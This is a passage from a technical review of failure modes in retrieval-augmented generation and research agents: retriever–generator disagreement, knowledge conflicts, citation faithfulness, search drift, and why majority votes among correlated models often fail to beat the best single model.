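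Randl and colleagues also count two kinds of disagreement. In wasted retrieval, the retriever's top document is not among the documents that most influenced the answer. In noise distraction, the most influential document is not among the retriever's top choices. They tested each of two retrievers with each of three generators (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B), giving the generator ten documents per question. The rates below use the top three documents as the cut-off.

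| Question set | Wasted retrieval | Noise distraction |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about one entity) | 40.5–77.5% | 31.5–83.0% |
| TREC CAsT (conversational search) | 32–47% | 30–48% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 16–41% | 15–44% |

Every rate above 70% came from Llama or Qwen on PopQA. If a generator's preferences were unrelated to the retriever's, these rates would be about 60–70%, depending on how the ranks are counted, so these two generators agreed with the retriever no better than chance on PopQA. Gemma's rates on the same questions with the same retrievers were only 31.5–41.5%, so the choice of generator made a large difference.

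The names of these failures are accurate only if the retriever's ranking is right. If the answer is in the document ranked seventh, a generator that relies on that document has corrected the retriever's mistake, but the measure still counts this as noise distraction. High agreement between the retriever and generator doesn't guarantee a true answer either, because both may favour the same wrong document.

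WARG is somewhat related to accuracy. Answers that contained a correct label were more than twice as likely to have a high WARG as a low one on PopQA, and more than four times as likely on QAMPARI. The documents averaged only about 50–90 words, and Randl and colleagues caution that longer ones may give different results.

### Ignoring good evidence and obeying bad evidence

Even when the retrieved text is sufficient, it may conflict with what the generator learned in training. Suppose the training data included an old copy of the handbook with a limit of five days. The generator should follow the new handbook if the retriever returns it, but reject a mistaken forum post that says thirty days. A generator that always prefers retrieved documents, or always prefers its memory, will fail in one of these cases.

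*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) tested how often models keep their own answers by replacing the correct answer in a passage with an invented one and telling the models to answer only from the passage. By its count, GPT-4o-mini kept the original answer in 47.1% of cases and three Qwen models did so in 33.1–42.5%. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the original answer appears to have counted as kept if its average probability per token was above 0.05, even if the model assigned the invented answer a far higher probability.

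Models can also rely too heavily on retrieved text. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions about popular misconceptions, each with the misconception as the retrieved text. The model answered only 15.0% correctly. The researchers did not ask the questions without the text, so it's unclear how many the model would have answered correctly on its own.

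They then tested possible remedies on 2,250 questions with altered passages, such as ones with a swapped name. Standard RAG answered 63.0% correctly. Telling the model to override a passage that contradicted established facts raised this to 73.5%. A longer prompt raised it to 78.1%. This prompt told the model to write down both the passage's answer and its own, find the claim behind any conflict, and then decide.

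The longer prompt did much worse when the passages were unaltered, scoring 67.2% compared with 84.9% for standard RAG. If *q* is the share of questions with altered passages, standard RAG scores 84.9 − 21.9*q* and the longer prompt scores 67.2 + 10.9*q*. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.54, so the longer prompt improves overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of questions have altered passages.

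Conflicts are probably much rarer than that in ordinary use. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) compared artificial test sets with text retrieved for checking real claims. The retrieved text rarely conflicted with the model's knowledge, and models rejected the text they were given less often than the artificial sets suggested. An attacker who can plant documents could make conflicts more common.

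Augenstein also reports that when researchers presented models with altered facts, the models were easier to persuade about facts that never change than about facts that change regularly. This is the opposite of what a RAG system needs, because keeping up with changing facts is one of the main reasons to use retrieval.

### Why studies of conflict disagree

Earlier studies disagreed about how often models accept a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models ignored such a passage about 47% of the time, while Jian Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models accepted one about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that results like these seem to conflict because researchers have compared different situations, which the paper calls regimes.

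In Regime 1, the model is given a document and a question, and the document's coherence matters most. Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another but left the rest of the passage about the original person, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer. In Regime 2, the model is also given its own answer, and how well it has learned the fact matters most. In Regime 3, the instructions specify which source to use, and they largely determine the outcome.

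Jeripity Venkata tested this on five models with 450 PopQA questions, mostly about creative works. The document was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In Regime 2, the model first answered without the document and then saw it in the next turn. Regime 3 used 100 of the questions. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Document only | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
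|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer almost every time, so the instructions had the largest effect of anything tested. DeepSeek's figure after giving its own answer is low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer in about a quarter of cases.

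GPT-5.5 and Llama also switched to the false answer less often when the fact was well known, as the paper predicted for Regime 2. GPT-5.5 switched for 94.6% of the most obscure facts but only 71.0% of the best-known ones, and Llama for 84.6% and 53.8%. Gemini's rate hardly changed. How the experiment presented the model's earlier answer also mattered. GPT-5.5 still accepted the false sentence 98.2% of the time when a single prompt merely told it what it had said before.

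These tests support the claims about Regimes 2 and 3 better than the claim about Regime 1. Every document was the same kind of confident sentence, so the study did not directly test whether coherence matters, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges. The gap between 47% and 96% could also reflect three years of change in the models.

The framework can also be stretched after the fact to fit results that seem to contradict it. When models received 50 to 100 passages, they almost stopped relying on memory, which the paper attributes to the amount of evidence turning Regime 2 into Regime 1. A stricter test would assign each experiment to a regime before the results are known.

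Or's result may be a counterexample. The prompt told the models to use only the passage, so under the rule for Regime 3 they should almost always have accepted the invented answer. The discrepancy may be due to the lenient scoring, the swapped names, or both, since swapping the names left passages that no longer quite made sense. Scoring the same answers by what the models wrote would help settle this.

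Many RAG systems tell the generator to answer only from the retrieved text. If these results carry over to longer documents, such a system will rarely ignore a clear passage, but it will also repeat any false claims in the retrieved text.

### What a citation can show

Many systems cite a passage for each claim, which lets readers check whether the passage supports it. A citation is correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the model's answer depended on the passage, so a correct citation may not be faithful.

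For example, a generator might take the ten-day limit from its training data and then cite the handbook page that gives the same limit. A reader who checks the page will find nothing wrong. But if the company changes the limit to twelve days, the system may go on answering ten, because the page never determined the answer. The citation agent in Anthropic's research product has a similar limitation. It adds citations to a finished report, so it can find a passage that supports a claim but can't show that the claim came from that passage.

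Removing the cited passage and asking again is one way to test faithfulness. Or's study turns this idea into a number by comparing how uncertain the model is about the correct answer with and without the passage. If *S*₀ is the uncertainty without the passage and *S*₁ the uncertainty with it, both measured as the average negative log-probability per token, the score is

(*S*₀ − *S*₁) / *S*₀

A score of 1 means the passage removed all uncertainty, and a score of 0 means it didn't help. If the average probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the score is 0.5.

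The score is least useful when the model can already answer correctly without the passage. *S*₀ is then close to zero, so a small loss of confidence can produce a huge negative score. GPT-4o-mini's average was −7,779 before Or limited the scores to between 0 and 1. More basically, if the model gives the same answer with and without the passage, the comparison can't show whether it used the passage. Changing the passage to support a different answer is more revealing, but models may treat text that contradicts their original answer differently from text that supports it.

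Like a citation, a model's written explanation can be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. Chen and colleagues tested this by taking the reasoning their longer prompt had produced and inserting a false statement that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the passage completely. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The accuracy of three Claude models barely changed, although the longer prompt had raised it by about 2 to 5 percentage points, so their answers showed no clear dependence on the written reasoning. Gemini's drop is harder to interpret because the inserted statement also worked as an instruction to trust the passage.

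### Which stage causes the most errors?

Leung and colleagues sorted errors into 16 types across four stages. Their system answered 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, and an automatic classifier assigned each of the 832 wrong answers to a stage. The researchers also labelled 377 wrong answers themselves, so their judgements can be compared with the classifier's.

| Stage | Classifier, all 832 errors | Classifier, 377 checked errors | Researchers, same 377 errors |
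|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 28.7% | 22.0% | 20.4% |
| Retrieval | 31.5% | 33.7% | 42.7% |
| Reranking | 7.1% | 11.9% | 12.2% |
| Generation | 32.7% | 32.4% | 24.7% |

The classifier and the researchers assigned only 57.8% of the errors to the same stage. The researchers looked for the earliest stage at which something went wrong, whereas the classifier started at the end and assigned the error to the generator if enough of the right passages had reached it. If the generator received nearly every passage it needed but the retriever had missed one, the researchers would assign the error to the retriever, while the classifier might assign it to the generator.

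By either count, most errors began before generation. Three types made up nearly three quarters of the classifier's total: retrieval that missed relevant passages (229 errors), splits that separated text from its context (207) and misinterpretation by the generator (178). Invented content accounted for only 34. But the classifier matched the researchers' choice of error type just 40.3% of the time, so these counts are rough.

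This seems to contradict Elchafei and colleagues, who found that models overrode evidence four to seven times as often as retrieval failed, but Leung and colleagues report shares of wrong answers only, while Elchafei and colleagues report shares of all facets, including those the model answered correctly from its own knowledge. The studies also define successful retrieval differently. Leung and colleagues checked whether the system had found the passages the dataset marks as relevant, while Elchafei and colleagues could count a similar passage even if it did not contain the answer.

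How common each type of error is also depends on the documents. On a second dataset, Leung and colleagues' classifier detected no splitting errors, because people had already divided the documents into self-contained paragraphs.

Each stage's share of the errors also changes as developers repair the system. When Leung and colleagues improved the splitting and passed on more passages, total errors fell from 832 to 534. Generation errors rose only from 272 to 288, but their share of the total rose from 32.7% to 53.9%. A high share of generation errors can therefore mean that the generator is poor or that the earlier stages are good. A more direct way to tell which is to replace one stage with a perfect version, as a later section explains.

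## How does a search that runs for many rounds lose the original question?

A research agent answers a question by searching many times. In each round, the model writes a query, reads the documents that a retriever returns, and updates its working answer. The loop ends when the model decides that it can answer or reaches a limit. In single-pass RAG, a mistake in the answer comes too late to affect retrieval, but in a research agent, a wrong working answer shapes the next query. The results are then likely to be about the wrong answer, and so seem to support it.

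Over many rounds, an agent's queries can stop addressing the original question, and a typical retriever receives only the latest query. The agent itself usually still has the question. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an agent that has it in its input in every round.

### A search that goes wrong in the first round

Suppose the library in the invented town of Harlow Bay burned down in 1962, and a user asks where the architect of its replacement studied. Lund, who studied in Leeds, designed the replacement, which opened in 1965. Decades later, Reeve designed another library for the town.

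| Round | Query | What the retriever returns | Working answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harlow Bay library fire 1962 architect | A report of the fire and a page about today's library by Reeve | The architect is Reeve |
| 2 | Reeve architect Harlow Bay library | Two articles about Reeve's design | Reeve, with more support |
| 3 | Reeve architect university | A profile that mentions a degree from Glasgow | Glasgow |
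| 4 | Reeve Glasgow architecture degree | Two more profiles with the same degree | Glasgow, ready to answer |

Every document is accurate and fits its query, and the agent could cite several of them correctly. But in round 1 the agent wrongly assumed that today's library was the one that replaced the burnt building. The later queries were all about Reeve, so they were unlikely to expose the error.

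More rounds help less once this has happened. Suppose a neutral query has a 50% chance of returning a page about Lund, and a query about Reeve has a 10% chance. If the rounds are independent, four neutral queries all miss Lund about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), while four queries about Reeve all miss Lund about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Similar queries tend to return the same pages, so the real chance of missing Lund is probably higher.

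Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BOUND*, call this persistent search drift and describe three forms. In wrong-anchor drift, the search moves to a related person or thing, as it did with Reeve. In constraint drift, the agent drops a condition. One agent, asked to find a video game from 2001–2007, left the dates out of its queries and answered *It Takes Two*. In local-topic drift, the agent follows a side topic. Another agent, asked to identify a volcano and then an insect associated with it, turned to reading about stick insects.

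### Does a wrong guess change what the agent finds?

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this feedback with ten models. A program generated 200 small fictional worlds, each with a question and 19–29 short documents, some supporting the right answer and some a wrong one. The agent could search or open documents up to eight times. In one version the user only asked the question, and in another the user also suggested the wrong answer and asked the agent to check it.

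The suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points. It also reduced by 41 points the share of runs in which the model's searches returned any evidence against the suggestion. In the 66 runs where GPT-5.6 Sol opened such evidence, it never gave the suggested answer, so nearly all the harm came from what it searched for. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 lost 15–22 points of accuracy even though their searches returned opposing evidence about as often as before. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect, so the feedback is not inevitable.

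The experiment probably overstates how strongly an agent's own guess steers it. The user supplied the wrong answer, and some models may have deferred to them. When agents stated their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The search tool also matched keywords, so any query that contained the suggested name favoured documents about that name.

Xiao and Yu also compared searching with reading everything at once. They put a document supporting the wrong answer either just above or just below one supporting the right answer on the first page of results. Putting the wrong answer's document first made that answer more common in nine models, by 8 to 66 points. When the models received all the evidence in full, without searching, order had a detectable effect on only one. But the searching agents had only three tool calls, which may explain part of the difference.

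Failed searches can keep an agent on the wrong path too. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 100% of runs when it started fresh, 87% after ten irrelevant steps, and 23.5% after ten steps towards a dead end. The other models' rates changed much less.

An agent can also reverse an early conclusion if the system gives it a way to. *DeepRewind* (2026) adds a layer that blocks risky conclusions and undoes those that new evidence contradicts. It reduced premature conclusions by 59.1% compared with an existing research agent. Later evidence overturned 46.4% of the conclusions the existing agent had accepted when it ran on the older GPT-4o and started from the least plausible of five beliefs.

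### The retriever's share and the agent's share

Xiao and Yu's experiment kept the search tool the same, so the difference came from the agents. On harder questions, a poor retriever can also be the cause. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for separating the effects of the retriever and the agent. It has 830 difficult questions, a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents, and a human-checked list of the documents that contain the evidence for each answer. Researchers can change the retriever while keeping the same agent, or skip the search and give the model all the evidence.

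The table shows accuracy with BM25, an older retriever that matches words, with the embedding-based Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and with no search at all.

| Agent | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | All evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |
| gpt-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | Not tested |

With the better retriever, gpt-4.1 failed on about 65% of the questions. It still failed on 6.5% when it had all the evidence, so about 58 of the 65 percentage points come from evidence it never received. Supplying the evidence replaces both the retriever and the agent's queries, so this test doesn't show how many of the 58 points each one caused.

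Changing one part at a time helps separate the retriever's effect from the model's. Replacing BM25 with the better retriever gained gpt-4.1 about 21 points, and then replacing gpt-4.1 with GPT-5 gained another 35. The size of each effect depends on the pairing, since GPT-5 gained only 14 points from the better retriever. GPT-5 searched about 22 times per question and gpt-4.1 about 9 times. Qwen3-32B searched less than once on average, so much of its failure came from hardly searching.

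Despite its risks, the search loop finds far more evidence than a single search. With the whole question as one query, the better retriever's top 100 documents contained 47.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5's searches returned at most about 109 documents per question, and these contained 79.0%.

Newer models have nearly solved this benchmark, but they still miss many questions when searching larger collections. Vuong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with one index and three harnesses, the software that carries out an agent's searches and selects the text it sees. Accuracy was 84.7%, 91.5% and 94.9%. The best harness, CORE, reranked the results, returned short snippets and replaced repeated ones with brief references. With CORE, accuracy was only 51.3% on 232 questions over 6 million Wikipedia articles and 68.4% on 57 questions over 553 million web documents. The questions also differed, so collection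 size may not explain the whole drop.

### Searches that stop finding anything new

In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) followed seven agents round by round. They used the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, 74 from the NeuCLIR collection of translated foreign-language documents, and 100 legal questions from Thomson Reuters. After each round they calculated recall, the share of relevant documents found so far. On BrowseComp-Plus, they also asked the agent for an answer in a separate branch, which left the main search undisturbed.

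Recall rose quickly and then levelled off for every agent on all three sets. Over the first 20 rounds, the agents found fewer and fewer new documents and kept returning to old ones. Accuracy also levelled off early, except with GLM-4.7 and Tongyi DeepResearch, where it kept rising slowly. In one search, the answer was available in round 8 but the agent continued to round 23.

A flat curve doesn't prove that an agent has lost the question, because the agent may have found everything within its reach. About 20% of the relevant documents on BrowseComp-Plus and about 40% on NeuCLIR were not found by any of the seven agents. A better test is to change the agent's direction, as the proposed remedy does, and see whether that helps.

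The remedy is a controller that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It looks at how many of the latest documents are new, how many of the question's conditions the evidence covers, how far the query differs from the previous one, and how similar it is to the original question. It then lets the search continue, stops it, or writes a query in a new direction. These are the results on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Agent | Accuracy without controller | Accuracy with controller | Searches without | Searches with |
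|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-Report | 11.7% | 12.0% | 14.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 23.0% | 26.4% | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 30.5% | 29.7% | 29.6 | 21.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.0% | 34.9% | 50.3 | 36.8 |
| ReAct | 35.7% | 39.1% | 35.3 | 25.4 |
| WebWeaver | 47.8% | 51.3% | 75.0 | 50.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 37.9% | 47.9% | 77.8 | 33.6 |

On average, the controller raised accuracy by 3 points and reduced the number of searches by 14, but it lowered AgentCPM-Explore's recall on NeuCLIR from 52.1% to 42.5%.

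Some of the gains may come from adding a stronger model, because Sonnet 4.5 wrote the new queries for several much smaller agents. ReAct and WebWeaver already ran on Sonnet 4.5, so their gains of about 3.5 points are better evidence for the controller itself. Tongyi's 10-point gain may partly reflect a weak starting point. In *AgentIR*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with the same retriever and no controller, and it scored 48.7% with only 31 searches.

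Individual searches show how the controller can help or harm. Without it, Tongyi spent 89 rounds looking for an actress who had been prosecuted over a play, found no relevant document and gave no answer. When the controller suggested looking at countries under political repression, Tongyi tried Turkey, then Greece, and answered correctly after 13 rounds. In another search, the controller stopped Tongyi after it had found the right film but before it had settled on that film, and the final answer was wrong.

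Comparing each query with the original question is the most direct guard against drift. But Soudani and colleagues included this comparison in every version of the controller they tested, so the comparison's separate effect is unknown.

### Failed queries, unused evidence and poor synthesis

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) classified the faults in agents' traces, with GPT-5 as the judge. Two models attempted 100 questions from BrowseComp, the live-web benchmark from which BrowseComp-Plus takes its questions. The figures are numbers of tasks, and MiroThinker's add up to more than 100.

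| Fault | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective queries | 47 | 41 |
| Relying on search snippets without opening the page | 17 | 20 |
| Stopping too early | 4 | 20 |
| Finding evidence but not using it | 12 | 2 |
| Following an irrelevant path | 9 | 3 |
| No fault | 17 | 14 |

Poor queries were therefore much more common than unused evidence, but the pattern varies with the task. On XBench-DS, a Chinese search benchmark, the judge decided that GPT-5-mini had stopped too early in 75 of 100 tasks. The model still answered 41 correctly, although the judge found only 19 free of faults. A fault in the trace therefore doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, and when the answer is wrong, the fault may not be the cause.

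Yu and colleagues gave 100 report-writing tasks to two systems, Open Deep Research with GPT-5 and Step Deep Research with Step-3.5-Flash. The GPT-5 system strayed from the user's goal or instructions in 51 reports, made claims its sources didn't support in 25, and mishandled conflicting sources or relied too heavily on some sources in 10. The Step system strayed from the goal or instructions in 7 reports, made unsupported claims in 80, and handled sources poorly in 23. Poor handling of sources was the only fault in three of the Step system's reports and in none of the GPT-5 system's.

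The two systems differ in both software and model, so it's unclear which caused the contrast. GPT-5 also judged reports that GPT-5 had written. The researchers suggest that agents lose sight of the user's instructions as material accumulates, but they didn't vary the amount of material to test this.

### Giving the retriever more than the query

If poor queries are often the problem, the retriever may need more information. Many research agents write out their reasoning before each query, and *AgentIR* gives the retriever that reasoning along with the query. In one search, the query was "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", which an ordinary retriever treated as a search for video game studios. The agent's reasoning showed that it was looking for a composer who had probably won a Grammy and made progressive house music in the back room of a studio.

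With Tongyi on BrowseComp-Plus, giving an existing retriever the agent's reasoning raised accuracy from 48.7% to 55.5%. Training the retriever on agents' queries without the reasoning raised it to 59.4%, and doing both raised it to 66.3%. The number of searches fell from 31 to 26. Reasoning alone raised GLM-4.7's accuracy only from 50.5% to 50.9%, but training with reasoning raised it to 64.7%.

Chen and colleagues also trained retrievers with other additions to Tongyi's query. Adding the original question gave 63.3%, and adding all earlier queries and reasoning gave 63.1%. When they also added as many of the retrieved documents as would fit, the result was only 60.0%. Earlier reasoning contains guesses that the agent has since rejected, while the latest reasoning tends to repeat what the agent has confirmed and leave out the failures.

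This should help more with vague queries than with wrong conclusions. In the Harlow Bay search, the latest reasoning would name Reeve as the architect, so the retriever would favor pages about Reeve even more strongly. *AgentIR* reports no separate test of such cases.

Niu and colleagues address them through training. A larger model reviews each step of a small agent's search using a brief that lists the original target, its conditions, the confirmed evidence and what is still missing. When the small agent goes wrong, the larger model writes a better step, and the small agent learns to prefer it. On BrowseComp-Plus, a 4-billion-parameter agent scored 14.9% before this training, 21.2% after training without the brief and 29.6% after training with it. The agent didn't have the brief during the test. With a different larger model, the brief added 4.5 points instead of 8.4. In the Harlow Bay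 search, the brief would have listed "replaced the library that burned down in 1962" as a condition that Reeve's building had yet to meet.

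## When do several models voting do worse than the best one alone?

The agent in the Harlow Bay search settled on the wrong architect and never corrected the mistake. Asking several models and taking the majority answer would guard against this if most of them named Lund, but if the same pages misled most of them, they would outvote any model that had the right answer.

A majority vote beats the best single model only if it corrects that model's wrong answers more often than it overrules its right ones. It can fail to do this when the other models are much weaker or when the models tend to make the same mistakes.

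### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, *N*, answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give the probability that the majority is right as

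∑ C(*N*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every *k* above *N*/2, and C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *N*. If *p* is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as the number of voters grows.

If three voters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The figure rises to 83.7% with five such voters and 90.1% with nine. Voting lowers accuracy when each voter is right less than half the time. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time give a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

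Condorcet's jury theorem assumes equally accurate voters, so it doesn't show that a majority will beat its best member. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, two others are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the best one when it is right. If the weaker models were right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 92.8% of the time.

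In practice, weak members noticeably reduce the accuracy of a vote. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, the majority vote scored 10 percentage points lower than the group's best member on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and 2 points lower on a mix of easier tests.

### The effective number of votes

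Now drop the assumption of independence. Let *X*ᵢ be 1 if model *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right. If every model is wrong with probability *e*, each *X*ᵢ has variance *v* = *e*(1 − *e*). If every two models have error correlation ρ, the covariance between their errors is ρ*v*. The share of wrong votes is the average of the *X*ᵢ, so its variance is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, divided by *N*²:

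[*Nv* + *N*(*N* − 1)ρ*v*] / *N*² = *v*[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] / *N*

With *M* independent voters, the variance would be *v*/*M*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

The effective number of voters is *N* when ρ is 0 and one when ρ is 1. For any positive ρ, it approaches 1/ρ as *N* grows, so adding more voters eventually brings almost no further benefit.

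Voters' errors can be correlated (ρ > 0) even when the voters have no contact with each other. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that separate samples from one model have correlated errors because some questions are harder for that model than others.

### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main test, MNLI, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The test used 1,000 pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and the most common human label counted as correct.

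The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of votes was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Five such judges would provide about 1.96 effective votes, and adding more could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. This limit applies only to judges whose errors are this correlated. Adding a judge with different weaknesses would lower the mean correlation and raise the limit.

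Kohli repeated the test with sentence pairs from another source (SNLI), a choice between two explanations (AlphaNLI) and a choice between two chatbot responses (RewardBench).

| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best judge | Majority predicted for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
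| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge beat the majority vote on three of the four tests and nearly tied with it on the fourth. Voting still beat picking a judge at random, since the nine judges averaged only 67.5% on MNLI.

Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence of a correct label than it seemed. All nine chose the same label for 319 of the MNLI pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

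The predictions in the last column allow for some questions being harder than others. Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them and found that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI with three groups and 13.5% with ten. Human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what is hard for a model, so difficulty may explain more than either estimate. The judges provided only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguous items are not the main cause of the shortfall.

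Using models from different developers made surprisingly little difference. Two models from the same developer had a correlation only 0.047 higher than two from different developers, and the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Dropping Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the majority's score on MNLI by just 0.2 points. Kohli's conclusion that no weighting can overcome the correlation between judges' errors is too strong, because giving all the weight to the best judge is a weighting. On SNLI, doing so would recover 6.5 of the 14 points between the majority's actual score and the score predicted for independent errors. Developers need correct labels to find the best judge, but labelling some examples may be a better use of money than paying for eight more judges.

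### Shared bias in numerical estimates

When models estimate a number, the usual aggregator is an average. Suppose each estimate contains a bias *b* that all the estimates share and a random error with variance σ², independent of the others. The expected squared error of an average of *N* estimates is then

*b*² + σ²/*N*

Averaging reduces the random part of the error but not the bias. Suppose a project will cost $100 million, and a model's estimates centre on $130 million with a standard deviation of $20 million. The root-mean-square error of one estimate is about $36 million. Averaging 100 estimates reduces it only to about $30 million.

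Fortuna and Bertalanič measured both parts of the error with ten small open models and 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. A model's repeated answers to one question tended to cluster around the same wrong value. This bias made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging unlimited samples from one model could remove only about 13%. Averaging five samples reduced the mean error from 1.84 to 1.73 orders of magnitude, and averaging thirty reduced it to 1.71.

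A model can have large biases on individual questions but none overall. Qwen3-8B overestimated some quantities and underestimated others, so its mean error across all the questions was close to zero, but that doesn't help someone who asks only one of them.

Combining different models worked much better, because their biases partly cancelled out. An average of five models from different developers had a mean error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for the best of the five alone. Still, all ten models in the study erred in the same direction on 31.5% of the questions. Some of that overlap came from bad reference answers. Excluding the 144 questions whose reference answers looked implausible lowered the figure to 19.1%, although bias still made up 82% of the squared error.

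The squared error of an averaged prediction never exceeds the average squared error of its members, though it can exceed that of the best member. A majority vote has no such guarantee and can do worse than its typical member.

### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

The effective number of votes depends only on how pairs of models behave, and this doesn't determine how often a whole group fails. Chen proves the point with three models that are each wrong half the time, where any two are wrong together a quarter of the time. At least two different pools fit that description. Suppose there are four equally common types of yes-or-no question:

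| Question type | Models that are wrong in pool A | Models that are wrong in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both pools, ρ is 0 for every pair, and the formula gives three effective votes. But the co-failure rate β, the share of questions on which every model is wrong, is 0 in pool A and 0.25 in pool B.

The majority is right 25% of the time in pool A and 75% of the time in pool B, so voting is much less accurate in the pool with the lower co-failure rate. In pool A, at least one model gets each question right, but the other two usually outvote it.

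### The co-failure ceiling

A rule that returns one of the models' own answers must be wrong whenever all the models are wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the co-failure rate. This applies to plain and weighted votes, to routers, which choose a model for each question, and to cascades, which pass a question to a stronger model when a cheaper one's answer seems uncertain. If the best model's accuracy is *a*, none of these rules can improve on it by more than 1 − β − *a*.

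Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on 17 of the 330 MATH-500 problems tested, which gives β = 0.052. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.030 to 0.081, so the accuracy ceiling could be from about 92% to 97%. With so few cases, faulty answer keys or grading would also affect the estimate. If five of the 17 failures were due to such faults, β would be 0.036.

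The best model solved 83.6% of the problems, and a perfect selector could at most close the 11.2-point gap to the measured ceiling of 94.8%. Real selectors may gain almost nothing. In a separate test on a mix of easier questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and the ceiling was 96.7%. Chen trained three routers and also asked GPT-5-mini to pick a model for each question. The best router closed 9% of the gap, with a confidence interval that included zero, and GPT-5-mini picked the overall best model every time. Apparently, the wording of a question is little help in predicting which model will answer it correctly.

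Adding a model to a pool can easily lower the accuracy of the majority vote, as the weaker models in Chen's groups of three did, even though it can never lower the ceiling, which is the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly.

### Can pairwise correlations predict β?

Chen also tried to predict β from pairwise correlations, using a standard statistical method which assumes that every model has a hidden score on each question and errs when the score falls below a cut-off. The correlation between two models' hidden scores is called their latent correlation. On MATH-500, it averaged 0.78, while ρ averaged 0.53.

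All 67 models were predicted to fail together on 2.1% of the problems, but the observed rate was about 2.5 times as high. An earlier version of the analysis mistakenly used ρ instead of the latent correlation, which makes the observed rate look 32 times as high as predicted.

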